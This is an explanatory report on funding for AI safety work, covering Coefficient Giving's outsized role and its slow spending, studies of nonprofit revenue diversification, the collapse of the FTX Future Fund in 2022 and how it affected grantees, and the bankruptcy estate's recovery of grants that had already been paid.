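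According to Coefficient Giving, many of its top grantees want no more than a minority of their funding to come from a single source. A group that caps any single source at about half its funding can accept about one more dollar from Good Ventures for each dollar it raises elsewhere. This protects the group, but a shortage of other donors can hold back its growth even when Coefficient is willing to pay for it.

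### When the main funder is wrong

Coefficient has criticised its own rate of spending on technical safety grants in 2024, which Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, called "too slow". He gave two main reasons. The organisation had struggled to make senior hires, including a failed search for someone with extensive technical safety experience. It had also been disappointed by the results of earlier technical grants, and was slow to notice that better AI models were making such research more useful by letting researchers test previously theoretical ideas on real systems.

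Peter Favaloro, who took over the technical grants in late 2024, has said in partial defence that when Open Philanthropy's staff looked for opportunities they were missing, they found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. But people are more likely to prepare a project if they expect someone to fund it. Coefficient's technical giving more than tripled after it published a detailed call for proposals in early 2025, which suggests that its own caution was partly responsible for the lack of ready projects in 2024. Some of the increase presumably came from better AI models and a larger team, so not all of those projects would necessarily have been good a year earlier.

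Coefficient Giving says it is glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already making independent grants in this area. That fund gave about $15 million in 2025, a tenth of what Coefficient's technical team gave after changing its mind. It could save some good projects from Coefficient's mistake, but it was too small to make up for the mistake across the field.

Open Philanthropy recognised early that information security, which includes protecting AI models from theft, was important, but for several years nobody on its staff was clearly responsible for it. Berger thinks the organisation was probably too slow there as well. In a field with several large funders, a gap like this at one of them would delay the work less.

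Coefficient tries to hear from people who disagree with it. It has funded groups that reached opposite conclusions about whether language models help people make biological weapons, and it gave the top prize in an essay contest to a paper that strongly challenged its views on AI risk, according to Berger and Oehlsen. This is good evidence against simple favouritism, though Coefficient still chooses which critics to fund.

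More funders would not automatically bring more variety. Critics have called the field a "near-monoculture", a charge that Campos and Schiff link to the influence of the rationalist community around LessWrong. In 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, looked through the biographies of AI safety grantmakers at five institutions and found nobody who had made grants outside the effective altruism movement. He had a grievance, since several funders had turned his group down, and public biographies can omit things. But people with similar careers may well make similar mistakes even if they work at different institutions.

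### What a dominant funder does well

A large funder can employ specialists, and its staff can compare a new proposal with hundreds of earlier ones. It can also decide quickly. Berger argues that pooled funds, in which several donors let one team choose the grants, share this advantage because the programme officer doesn't have to persuade each donor separately and a grantee can avoid raising its budget from many sources. A Coefficient investigation typically takes 20 hours of a grantee's time. If five funders each supplied a fifth of the budget and each took that long, the grantee would spend 100 hours raising the same amount. Separate funders can also give too much to one group because they don't know what the others are doing.

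Overheads seem to be low too. Coefficient Giving reports that it moves more money and makes more grants per employee than most philanthropies of roughly its size for which it could find data. The few that move much more money per employee tend to pass it to other grantmakers, whose staff then do the grantmaking. The comparison covers all of Coefficient's causes, not just AI safety, and low staffing can also keep grantees waiting longer.

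A funder with this much money and few people to persuade can also make unusual bets. MATS was a cheap bet that succeeded. In 2017 Coefficient made a grant to OpenAI that was much larger than its grants to other groups working on AI risk, and Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that explaining its full thinking would be "prohibitively difficult". It hoped, among other things, to improve connections between OpenAI and researchers concerned about risk. OpenAI has since become one of the companies racing to build the most powerful systems, and some people in the field now consider the grant a serious mistake. A funder that had to convince several equals might not have funded MATS, but it might have had to defend the OpenAI grant more thoroughly.

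### Evidence from other nonprofits

Nonprofit managers often hear that they should have as many sources of income as possible. ChiaKo Hung and Mark Hager tested this advice in a 2019 meta-analysis, which combined the results of earlier studies. In Nonprofit Quarterly, they describe those results as "messy and conflicting". Diversification sometimes helps an organisation's finances, sometimes harms them and sometimes makes no difference. The results conflict partly because researchers define financial health in different ways, from revenue growth to survival.

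It makes sense that the results vary. A second source of income can keep an organisation going when the first one fails, and it gives managers more freedom. But it costs money to pursue, because writing grant applications and selling services take different skills. Donors may also give less if they think someone else is already paying. An AI safety group with a well-publicised grant from Coefficient could easily have this problem.

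The effect of diversifying revenue also depends on the type of organisation. *Revenue composition and financial health of nonprofit humanitarian and emergency health services* used tax data on 11,335 emergency nonprofits from 2003 to 2020 and found that diversification harmed their finances. *The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Expected Revenue and Volatility* found that the usual assumption that more varied income gives a nonprofit steadier but lower revenue did not hold reliably, and that the effect depended on which kind of income replaced which.

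Timing matters too. Choi, in a University of Georgia dissertation, found that diversified nonprofits had steadier revenue in normal conditions but that the benefit shrank in a recession. A simple formula shows why this could happen. Suppose a grantee has n equal funders, each funder's giving varies by the same amount σ (its standard deviation), and every pair of funders has the same correlation ρ. The grantee's total income, measured on the same scale, then varies by

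σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

With four equal funders whose contributions are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), income varies half as much as it would with one. If the correlation is 0.8, it varies 92% as much, so the three extra funders add little stability. *Nonprofit Revenue Strategy and Downside Risk*, which uses financial data from 2008 to 2012, therefore considers whether sources of income fall together as well as how evenly income is divided among them. It also emphasizes extreme losses, which threaten an organization's survival and happen more often than standard models predict.

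None of this research fully answers the question for AI safety. Most such studies measure how income divides between types, such as donations, fees and government money. A charity funded entirely by equal grants from ten foundations would count as highly concentrated, although it could lose any one of them and keep 90% of its budget.

*How Nonprofits Get Really Big* (Foster and Fine, 2007), which people often cite in favour of concentration, looked at concentration in types of funding rather than in individual funders. It identified 144 American nonprofits, excluding hospitals and colleges, that had started since 1970 and reached $50 million in annual revenue by 2003. Of the 110 with solid financial data, about 90% had one dominant type of funding, which supplied just over 90% of their money on average. Bridgespan (2016), the consultancy where Foster and Fine worked, found much the same in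 a newer group of large nonprofits, and Bridgespan (2024) still thinks that nonprofits often do best with one or two types.

These studies describe organisations that succeeded. More than 200,000 American nonprofits had opened since 1970, and Foster and Fine didn't check how many small ones had also relied on one type of funding and then closed. Their finding shows that a nonprofit can grow large this way, but not that concentration improves its chances. Philanthropic foundations were the dominant source for only two of the 126 largest organisations on the list, though for many others the source was unknown.

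The leaders Foster and Fine interviewed took care not to depend on a single funder. Population Services International, a global health organisation, got more than 90% of its money from the US Agency for International Development when its revenue was about $4 million a year. By the time its revenue had passed $200 million, most of its money still came from governments, but Germany, Britain, the Netherlands and the United Nations were also contributing. An AI safety group that wanted to grow the same way on philanthropy would need several funders able to make very large grants.

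## The collapse of the FTX Future Fund in 2022

For most of 2022, AI safety had two very large funders, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and the FTX Future Fund. The Future Fund was part of the charitable arm of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried ran. It launched in late February, had committed more than $130 million by June, and stopped operating in November, when FTX went bankrupt.

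### Launch and first grants

The FTX Future Fund (2022) planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year and thought it could in principle give away $1 billion. Bankman-Fried provided most of the money, and Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh made major contributions. All four were senior figures at FTX or its sister trading firm, Alameda Research, so grantees depended on the fortunes of one business even though the fund had several donors.

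The fund started with a team of four, who needed ways to give money away quickly. Their open call drew over 1,700 applications in three weeks, and they funded 69. They also gave budgets to more than 100 "regrantors", most of whom could spend between $100,000 and a few million dollars. Regrantors proposed grants and the team checked them, mainly for possible harms and conflicts of interest, usually within 72 hours. The team chose another 25 grants and investments itself.

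The FTX Future Fund published its totals in June 2022, and a table for each method shows how much went to AI.

| Who chose the grants | All causes | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 grants, $31 million | 60 grants, $11 million |
| Staff, from the open call | 69 grants, $27 million | 15 grants, $5 million |
| Staff, directly | 25 grants, $73 million | 1 grant, $5 million |
| **Total** | **262 grants, $132 million** | **76 grants, $20 million** |

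AI received 15% of the money but 29% of the grants. The totals include some investments in companies, such as $10 million for a vaccine developer. The rows don't add up exactly because the fund rounded its figures.

More than half of the AI money came through regrantors, which probably made it harder to replace. The fund's staff thought that other funders would probably have supported the best of the grants they chose directly, but not the regrants, most of which went to opportunities the staff wouldn't otherwise have known about. Apart from one $5 million grant, the AI regrants averaged about $100,000. A small project that only one regrantor had noticed would have trouble finding a new funder quickly.

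### Plans that depended on the money

The fund particularly wanted projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year. On its application form, it asked how much money a project could productively use "at maximum scale".

Some AI grantees planned several years of work around their grants, according to *FTX grants*, a copy of the fund's public grant list. The Federation of American Scientists expected $1 million to support two people for three years to work on AI policy and skilled immigration. A PhD student at Columbia expected to pay research assistants for three years. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, had $1.5 million to share with students and collaborators for work on alignment theory. Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, was starting up with $95,000.

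Fast decisions also let the fund influence people's career choices. It approved a grant for Braden Leach, a law graduate, within 24 hours so that he could choose biosecurity work over a pending offer from a law firm. Such speed helps a young field recruit, but it also makes a broken promise more harmful, because people may turn down other work before they receive the money.

### Bankruptcy and unpaid grants

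In early November 2022 CoinDesk, a cryptocurrency news site, reported on the close financial ties between FTX and Alameda. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, much of which FTX had already spent, invested or given away. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

The Future Fund's team, by then five people, resigned as FTX collapsed. Reuters' *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023) dates the resignations to 11 November, but Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, reported early that morning that the team had resigned on Thursday, 10 November.

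In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. They gave no total for the unpaid grants.

Two other totals are often cited in its place. One is the $132 million from June. The fund said only that it had "made" grants and investments of that size, but Reuters describes the money as spent. Promised grants could take a long time to be paid. A PhD student at Cambridge, for instance, was still waiting for $158,000 when FTX collapsed, and had to put his studies on hold.

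The other figure, from news reports, is roughly $160 million in commitments by the autumn. This fits the fund's own numbers, since in June it expected to make about $25 million of further grants soon, which would have brought the total to $157 million. But the $160 million, too, includes grants the fund had already paid, so the unpaid part must have been smaller.

FTX and its associates had given or promised over $530 million to more than 70 AI-related organisations, according to a New York Times report summarised in *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*. Of this, $500 million was an investment that the AI company Anthropic had already received. The remaining sum, about $30 million, is the same amount that the Future Fund had reportedly earmarked for AI safety.

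The fund's June total for AI was $20 million, so the other $10 million probably consists of later grants, or of grants that the fund had put in another category. Unpaid AI safety grants therefore came to $30 million at most. The real figure was surely lower, because at least some grantees had their money. (Many of them then worried about having to return it.)

### How the shock reached other grantees

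The collapse also affected organisations that had never dealt with FTX. Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX either, but it could expect funding requests from many of the Future Fund's grantees, and its own resources had shrunk.

Suppose a funder has $100 million and receives $150 million of reasonable requests, so it can fund two-thirds of them. If another funder's collapse brings in $50 million of further requests, the funder can meet only half. If its own budget also falls by 10%, it can meet 45%. Some applicants will now be turned down who would have received a grant for the same work before the collapse.

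In the first days of the crisis, Open Philanthropy announced that it would have to raise its "bar", the standard a grant must meet, for work aimed at the long-term future. Its reasons included the likely loss of FTX's money, falls in the stock market, including in Meta's shares, and a growing number of good projects. The field's remaining large funder therefore became poorer in the same year that the other failed. Public estimates of Moskovitz and Tuna's net worth made the position look worse than it was, because part of their money was already in foundations.

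Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in AI risk, biosecurity and effective altruism community building because it didn't yet know how far to raise its bar for funding. It hoped to know more within about a month. It would still honour existing commitments, make urgent grants that looked very strong, and give core grantees enough money to avoid harmful disruption. In November 2022, for example, it gave about $1.5 million to support MATS. The pause left organisations that were about to apply or due for renewal at more risk than those with signed grants.

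Some people who replied to the announcement thought Open Philanthropy should respond by spending more. One argued that the researchers and their ideas were still available and that the Future Fund had already vetted many of the projects, so an extra dollar should now achieve more than usual. Another didn't think FTX's approval was enough to justify funding a project. If the weakest fifth of its projects weren't worth funding, keeping them alive for a year would waste money, and a three-month exit grant would be kinder and cheaper. Both arguments have some merit. Open Philanthropy could have drawn more on its capital for a year, but it had no particular reason to trust every choice made by more than 100 regrantors.

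The pause lasted about seven weeks, but Karnofsky (2023) did not announce its end until 30 January, about a month later, in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*. Anyone relying on public statements would have thought the pause was still in force for most of January.

Open Philanthropy kept its higher funding bar after the pause and expected to drop more existing grantees than usual, although it generally tried to give them time to plan. This shock was slower and gentler than a bankruptcy, but it could affect many groups that had never applied to the Future Fund.

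### Emergency money

Open Philanthropy also invited applications from Future Fund grantees who had never received their money, grantees who had received it but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors, and anyone else the collapse had affected. One applicant reported that the form's instructions were to submit the old FTX proposal and not to write anything new.

Open Philanthropy judged applications to the programme by the same standard as any others, with some allowance for the value of continuity, and warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction. It aimed to meet applicants' deadlines, or to answer within six weeks if the request wasn't urgent, but said it might take longer while it worked out its new funding bar. Ajeya Cotra handled much of the technical AI work, so even with ample money, Open Philanthropy could rescue projects only as fast as a few people could read their proposals.

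The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) was better prepared because it already had a system for fast grants. Its volunteer "speculation grantors" each had a budget and could recommend grants at any time, outside the usual rounds. Jaan Tallinn doubled these budgets in response to the crisis, according to *SFF is doubling speculation rapid grant budgets*.

Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source* describes about 20 grantors with a combined budget of roughly $10 million, up from $4 million when the programme began. The increase may not all have been due to FTX, since grantors could also earn larger budgets, and the money was open to all applicants, including those with no connection to FTX. By February 2025, the programme had grown to about 40 people with around $20 million to recommend, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's Speculation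 Grants Program*.

Other help came quickly but in small amounts. Nonlinear, a nonprofit that supports AI safety projects, offered Future Fund grantees up to $10,000 each to tide them over, and applying took less than ten minutes. The Future Fund had listed Nonlinear itself for $250,000. An AI safety microgrant round offered up to $2,000 per project from a total of $6,000. These sums could cover one person's rent for a month or several, but not the salaries of a research group.

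The larger alternative sources of funding were slow. The US National Science Foundation announced a $20 million programme for AI safety research, $5 million of it from Open Philanthropy. Its first deadline was in late May 2023, more than six months after the collapse.

### More applicants for the remaining funds

SFF reported many emails from organisations that wanted fast funding. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was another natural place for individuals and new projects to apply, but it was far smaller than the Future Fund. Its payout report, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), lists $13.0 million in recommended grants over the 16 months from January 2022. The Future Fund had committed one and a half times that amount to AI alone in about four months.

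The LTFF accepted 37% of applications over those 16 months, or 50% excluding those it rejected at first glance. These rates combine ten months before the collapse with six months after it, so they don't show whether grants became harder to get.

The signs of crowding are clearer later in 2023. Lightspeed Grants, a new programme that Tallinn partly funded, had about $5 million and received around 600 applications. By September the LTFF's managers estimated that they needed another $450,000 a month to fund the projects they wanted to support. Former FTX grantees can't account for all of this. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX's bankruptcy, and many more people wanted to work on AI safety as a result. Open Philanthropy was also reducing its direct support for the LTFF, partly to make the two organisations more independent. The Future Fund would have been an obvious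 place for many of the new applicants to apply.

### What happened to the AI safety projects

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, was among the luckier grantees. It had received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation earlier in 2022 and decided to set the whole amount aside for FTX's customers or creditors. The decision was particularly easy because ARC hadn't spent most of the money and other supporters were willing to fill the gap, according to its *Funding from FTX* (2022).

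Through its call for grantees affected by the collapse, Open Philanthropy recommended $350,000 over three years for research by Tom Goldstein's group at the University of Maryland on how neural networks generalise to cases unlike those in their training. It also recommended a total of $753,162 to help individual grantees change careers, which suggests that some of their projects ended.

The Future Fund's list included $200,000 for AI Safety Support, which helped new researchers enter the field. Open Philanthropy's November grant for MATS went through AI Safety Support, so the organisation still had a major backer.

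ARC and AI Safety Support already had links to other funders, and Goldstein had a university post. That may be why information about them is easy to find. A new project that closed because its only grant never arrived would probably leave much less public information.

The Future Fund's own list includes cases beyond the well-known ones. The July 2022 copy has 112 entries, 34 of which have AI safety or AI policy as a main purpose. Those 34 are worth about $13.7 million in total. The sample below consists of all 15 that were worth at least $250,000 each, which total $12.1 million.

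| Grantee | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ought | $5,000,000 | Elicit, an AI research assistant |
| Lionel Levine, Cornell | $1,500,000 | Alignment theory |
| Federation of American Scientists | $1,000,000 | AI policy and skilled immigration |
| Anca Dragan, Berkeley | $800,000 | Learning human values |
| Sergey Levine, Berkeley | $600,000 | Deception and persuasion by AI |
| ML Safety Scholars | $490,000 | Nine-week summer course |
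| Olle Häggström, Chalmers | $380,000 | Research and outreach on AI risk |
| Gabriel Recchia, Cambridge | $380,000 | Models that find flaws in other models' arguments |
| ALTER | $320,000 | Building links with academics on AI safety and biological risk |
| Brian Christian | $300,000 | Book on human values and alignment |
| AI Safety Camp | $290,000 | Part of two directors' salaries, and events |
| Daniel Brown, Utah | $280,000 | Checking whether AI systems share human values |
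| Modeling Transformative AI Risks | $272,000 | Quantitative model of AI risk |
| AI Impacts | $250,000 | Survey of AI researchers |
| Inverse Scaling Prize | $250,000 | Contest to find tasks where larger models do worse |

Six of the grants, worth $3.9 million, were for researchers at universities. The professors among them had salaries from elsewhere, so if a grant went unpaid, they would more likely have lost students, assistants or computing than their own jobs. AI Safety Camp was relying on the fund for only part of its directors' pay. Ought's grant made up 41% of the sample, so any estimate of the damage depends heavily on whether the fund had paid it. The summer course was the only project that should clearly have finished before November.

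The list doesn't include payment dates or results, so it shows which groups were exposed to the collapse but not which were harmed. A group that is still running may have received all of its FTX money, replaced it, or managed with less.

The list is also incomplete, with fewer than half of the 76 AI grants that the fund had counted in June. It omits the $5 million AI grant that staff chose directly and most of the fund's small grants to university students. ARC, Goldstein and the Cambridge student don't appear on it either. The missing grantees were often students and newcomers with small grants, who were the least likely to have reserves or another funder.

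### Did the field shrink or grow more slowly?

The size of the loss depends on whether it includes only unpaid grants or also grants the fund would have made later. From late February to June 2022, the fund committed money to AI at a rate of about $60 million a year. That rate might have fallen, because the fund had no immediate plans to repeat its open call. But regrantors had used only $31 million of the more than $100 million set aside for them. If they had divided the rest in the same way, about $25 million more would have gone to AI.

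The nearest full-field estimate to compare this with is $111.2 million for 2024, from *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. Funding in 2023 may well have been lower, so the table also shows the result for an assumed total of $80 million.

| Loss | Amount | Share of $80 million | Share of $111.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the AI grants counted in June 2022 | $10 million | 13% | 9% |
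| Everything earmarked for AI safety | $30 million | 38% | 27% |
| A year of AI grants at the fund's early rate | $60 million | 75% | 54% |

The unpaid grants probably equaled between a tenth and a quarter of the field's annual funding. This was a serious loss that the field could withstand, but it could end a single project. The loss of expected growth was much larger, though that growth had never been safe to count on, since FTX had been giving away money while it secretly owed billions to its customers.

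Funding from the movement's main donors may have fallen for a time. The July 2023 version of the same overview projected that they would give about 30% less to AI safety in 2023 than in 2022. This projection was probably too pessimistic, because it seems to have underestimated Open Philanthropy's grants for the rest of the year.

Other funders were growing. SFF gave about $18 million in 2022 and expected to give $30–42 million in 2023. The expected increase alone was about as large as the Future Fund's AI commitments, although not all of SFF's money goes to AI. Across all causes, Open Philanthropy recommended over $650 million in 2022, and according to its review of 2023, its annual giving passed $750 million. These totals don't show how much went to AI safety, but they make a long contraction unlikely. By 2024 Open Philanthropy was committing $168 million a year to AI safety work.

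The field most likely had a difficult year, in which some projects closed or were delayed, and then continued to grow from a lower level than people had planned for. New funders also appeared, such as the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, and Manifund began a regranting programme with about $2 million, a much smaller version of the Future Fund's experiment.

None of them could replace the Future Fund as a second large funder with its own opinions. Even in 2024, Open Philanthropy's technical safety team committed less than the Future Fund's early annual rate of AI funding, though that rate also covered policy and training. If the Future Fund had survived, researchers whom Open Philanthropy was slow to fund would have had somewhere else to apply, although some of its grants would no doubt have turned out badly.

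## Claims for the return of grants already paid

FTX's bankruptcy estate could demand money back from grantees that had received it before the bankruptcy. A bankrupt company's estate consists of everything the company owns or can recover, and its managers try to collect as much as possible for the company's creditors. At FTX, this was the job of a new chief executive, John J. Ray III, and his lawyers.

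The AI safety money at risk included at least $7.75 million that ARC and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had together received, equivalent to about a quarter of the $30 million that FTX had reportedly earmarked for AI safety.

### How an estate can recover a gift

US bankruptcy law lets an estate undo some of the payments a debtor made before filing. Otherwise, a failing company could give its remaining money to friends and leave nothing for its creditors. The filing date, which for FTX was 11 November 2022, determines how old a payment the estate can undo.

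The shortest window is for preferences, which are payments that put one creditor ahead of the others. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy* (2024), the estate can recover a payment made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing if it went to a creditor, settled an existing debt, and gave that creditor more than a liquidation would have. The debtor must also have been insolvent, but the law presumes this for those 90 days. The window is a year for insiders, such as a company's directors. FTX's 90 days began on 13 August 2022.

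This rule fits grants badly. If a funder has no legal duty to pay a grant, the payment doesn't settle a debt and so isn't a preference. A grantee with an enforceable agreement, on the other hand, is a creditor, so a firmer promise can make a last-minute payment easier to attack. (It might still be able to argue that the payment was part of the funder's ordinary business.)

The rule on fraudulent transfers is much more dangerous for charities. It covers payments made in the two years before the bankruptcy filing, which includes everything the Future Fund ever paid, and it applies even if the grantee did nothing wrong. Under the U.S. Code, the estate can recover a payment in cases of actual fraud, where the debtor intended to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors. It can also recover a payment in cases of constructive fraud, which requires no intent to harm. In those cases, the debtor received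 less than "reasonably equivalent value" and was insolvent, or had too little money for its business or its debts. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI), in *The Trustees Power to Avoid Fraudulent Transfers*, an estate needs clear and convincing evidence of an intent to defraud, but only has to show that insolvency was more likely than not.

A gift fails the equal-value test almost by definition. If FTX gave $1 million to an alignment group, its creditors were $1 million worse off, however good the research was. They would have lost little if FTX had instead bought $1 million of computers at a fair price, because the estate could sell the computers. The remaining question is whether the donor was insolvent when it gave. FTX's insolvency in 2022 was hard to dispute, given how much it secretly owed its customers.

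A bankruptcy estate can sometimes reclaim grants paid more than two years before the bankruptcy filing. The U.S. Code's *Trustee as lien creditor and as successor to certain creditors* lets it use any state law that an ordinary unpaid creditor could have used, and many states allow claims going back four years.

Congress created an exemption for charitable gifts, partly because bankruptcy trustees seemed to be trying more often to recover donations to churches, according to ABI. The exemption blocks claims of constructive fraud over gifts of up to 15% of the donor's gross annual income, or more if the gift fits the donor's usual practice. But the donor must be a "natural person", so gifts from FTX's companies and its foundation didn't qualify. The exemption also doesn't block claims of actual fraud.

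### Defences and the deadline

A recipient that acted in good faith can keep the money to the extent that it gave the debtor something of value in exchange. For example, a caterer who fed FTX's staff could keep a fair fee. A grantee may not have this defense, even if it spent its grant exactly as promised, because any valuable research it did was not for FTX's creditors.

A binding grant agreement may not protect a grantee from these claims. Paying off a debt counts as value, but the estate can also cancel obligations that the debtor took on during the same two years, and the Future Fund made all its promises in 2022.

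The estate can also pursue people who later received the money from a grantee. The U.S. Code's *Liability of transferee of avoided transfer* protects a later recipient who gave value in good faith without knowing that the original payment was open to challenge. A researcher on a grantee's payroll is therefore well protected, because they worked for the salary, but a student who received a regrant as a gift is less so.

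The estate has two years to sue from the "order for relief". When a company files for its own bankruptcy, that order takes effect on the filing date. FTX filed on 11 November 2022, so its main deadline was 11 November 2024. If a court appoints a trustee during the two years, the estate gets at least a year from the appointment, but no trustee replaced Ray's team at FTX.

### From money in the bank to a possible debt

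A grantee can owe the estate money that it has already spent. Suppose a research group received $1 million from FTX and has spent $600,000 of it. It has $1.2 million in the bank from all sources and spends $100,000 a month, so it has a year of runway. Setting aside the unspent $400,000 would reduce that to eight months, and setting aside the full $1 million would reduce it to two months.

The group's managers can't sensibly offer anyone a long-term job until they know which of these figures is right. Even a fairly small chance of a claim matters. A 30% chance of owing $1 million has the same expected cost as a $300,000 bill, but it is worse for the group, which could pay $300,000 but might not survive owing $1 million. The group would also need a lawyer, even if the estate never sued.

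New donors also have a reason to wait, since their money might go to FTX's creditors instead of research. Effective Ventures, a pair of charities that housed 80,000 Hours and other effective altruism projects, addressed this worry when it settled with FTX's estate, emphasising that new donations would not pay for the settlement.

ARC had much less to fear because most of its grant was unspent and other donors were ready to help. ARC thought the moral question was harder for groups that had already spent their grants, especially on projects they would not otherwise have started.

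### How the cases ended

| Grantee | FTX money at issue | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | $1.25 million | Returned by 2024, less legal and administrative costs |
| Center for AI Safety | At least $6.5 million | Estate sought a subpoena in October 2023; final outcome unclear |
| Effective Ventures, US | $22.5 million from 2022, $2.7 million from 2018–19 | Repaid all the 2022 money; estate dropped the older claims |
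| Effective Ventures, UK | $4.2 million from 2022 | Repaid in full |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | – | Returned its FTX funds after settlement proceedings |
| GiveWell and New Ventures Fund | $1.5 million | Agreed to repay half each, less costs |
| CarbonPlan | $200,000 | Agreed to return it |
| Stanford University | About $5.5 million | Agreed to return it in full |

ARC had said it might change its mind about returning its grant if FTX's customers unexpectedly got all their money back. In October 2024 a court approved a plan to repay them in full, based on what their holdings were worth when FTX failed. ARC still returned the grant that year.

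CAIS, a San Francisco nonprofit that does research and public advocacy on AI risk, was less cooperative. FTX had sent it the money between May and September 2022, so all of the payments fell within the two-year window and some may have fallen within its last 90 days. The estate said in a court filing, quoted in PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried's Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023), that CAIS refused to account voluntarily for the payments. A phone call in August 2023 and emails in October didn't settle the matter, and CAIS didn't reply to a formal request. The estate then asked the court for a subpoena. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) describes the motion as a request for information about the payments and any contracts, so the estate was not yet claiming the money. Public reports don't make clear whether CAIS eventually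 repaid anything.

Effective Ventures made the largest repayment. Its American and British charities together paid the estate $26,786,503, exactly what they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, started an online discussion of the court papers on the American settlement, in which one participant thought Effective Ventures probably had no workable defence for the 2022 money. The claims for 2018 and 2019 were weaker because those payments were outside the two-year window, most were over four years old when FTX filed for bankruptcy, and it would have been harder to show that the donor was already insolvent.

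The law firm Mintz investigated Effective Ventures' relationship with FTX and found no evidence that anyone at the charities had known about the fraud. The charities still repaid all the money they had received from FTX in 2022. They may have wanted to protect their reputation as well as avoid a lawsuit, but the repayment is consistent with the law, which gives innocent recipients of gifts little protection.

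Only part of this money had been for AI safety. Most of the American charity's share was for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview, and about $750,000 was for the Long-Term Future Fund. Effective Ventures paid the settlement partly with money from an unnamed donor who had agreed to this use. Habryka guessed that the donor was Open Philanthropy, which is plausible because Civil Society's *Charity agrees to repay millions to failed US crypto platform's estate* quotes accounts that list Open Philanthropy and individual donors as the charity's main sources of income. If so, the field's largest remaining funder helped repay FTX's creditors as well as rescuing some of FTX's grantees.

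Effective Ventures also announced that its projects would become independent organisations over the next year or two. Sharing a legal entity had made projects easier to start, but meant that a claim over one project's grant was a claim against the charity that housed all of them.

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative helps university researchers who work on risks to humanity's survival. It posted about its settlement on the Effective Altruism Forum because many readers there had received FTX money and might face claims too.

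Outside AI safety, most grantees repaid all or nearly all of the money. Pollard and Randles (2023) reported Stanford's decision in *Stanford University will return 'entirety' of gifts alleged to total $5.5 million*, on the day news broke of a lawsuit against Bankman-Fried's parents. The gifts had mainly been for pandemic research. The newsroom ProPublica (2022) promised to return the $1.6 million it had received of a planned three-year, $5 million grant, and it reached an agreement with the estate in November 2023.

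FTX's charity sent CarbonPlan, a climate research nonprofit, an unsolicited donation of $200,000 in 2021, and CarbonPlan spent much of it on research. The estate's lawyers emailed CarbonPlan about the donation at the end of December 2023, more than a year after the bankruptcy. *We're returning our unsolicited donation from FTX* (Freeman, 2024) calls the loss painful but says it will hardly affect CarbonPlan's work.

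GiveWell received its $1.5 million through another charity, New Ventures Fund, and directed the money to its recommended charities in May 2022. In 2024 it paid the estate $625,000 from its unrestricted funds, which protected those charities from claims. A large intermediary can therefore absorb a clawback for smaller groups, but only if it has unrestricted funds to do so.

These cases probably overstate how often grantees repaid everything, because an organisation has more reason to announce returning the money than keeping it.

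### Small grants and the end of the deadline

FTX's lawyers started with the largest of its more than 1,200 charitable donations and worked down. By 2024 they had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing them. They concluded that the smallest donations would cost more to pursue than they were worth. At $2,000 an hour, 50 hours of a senior lawyer's work would cost $100,000, which was about the average size of the Future Fund's AI regrants.

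Many individual researchers were therefore fairly safe from the start, but they couldn't be sure of it in 2022. One recipient of a small grant eventually gave all of it to global health and poverty charities, partly because the deadline had passed, so the money went to neither the estate nor the original project.

On 30 October 2024, just before the deadline, the estate asked the court to approve settlements worth about $21 million with a bank and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Reaches Settlements With Silicon Valley Charity, Evolve Bank* (2024). The bank's settlement accounted for $12.77 million and the foundation's for the remaining $8 million or so. The foundation also pays some of Coefficient Giving's grants, so claims can reach intermediaries as well as final recipients.

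After the deadline for suing passed on 11 November 2024, most grantees that the estate hadn't sued faced little further risk. A demand letter alone didn't extend the deadline. A grantee could still be at risk if it had signed a "tolling agreement", which pauses the time limit while the two sides negotiate. Grantees outside the United States might also face claims under local law (New Zealand, for example, has a six-year limit), although an estate is unlikely to hire foreign lawyers over a small grant.

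Suits the estate had already filed, such as the one over Lightcone's grants, could also continue past the deadline. Wittenberg (2025) reported in *FTX Ends 6 Suits Over Political Donations In Ch. 11* that FTX did not agree until July 2025 to drop six suits over roughly $28.75 million in political donations.

### Why donated shares are safer

Many of the donors AI safety groups now hope to attract hold shares in AI companies, often earned as employees. If an engineer at such a company gives $3 million of shares to a research group and the company later goes bankrupt, its estate would normally have no claim on the group, because the engineer had earned the shares and owned them.

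The engineer's own creditors could have a claim, but only if the engineer also went bankrupt. Their claim would then be subject to the charity exemption, which covers shares as well as cash when the donor is a person. A $3 million gift might exceed 15% of the engineer's income for the year, in which case the exemption would depend on whether the engineer usually gave that much.

FTX's $500 million investment in Anthropic shows how much it matters whether FTX received something of value for its money. It received shares, which its estate later sold for more than twice what FTX had paid. Creditors gained from that deal, whereas ARC had nothing comparable to offer them for its $1.25 million grant.

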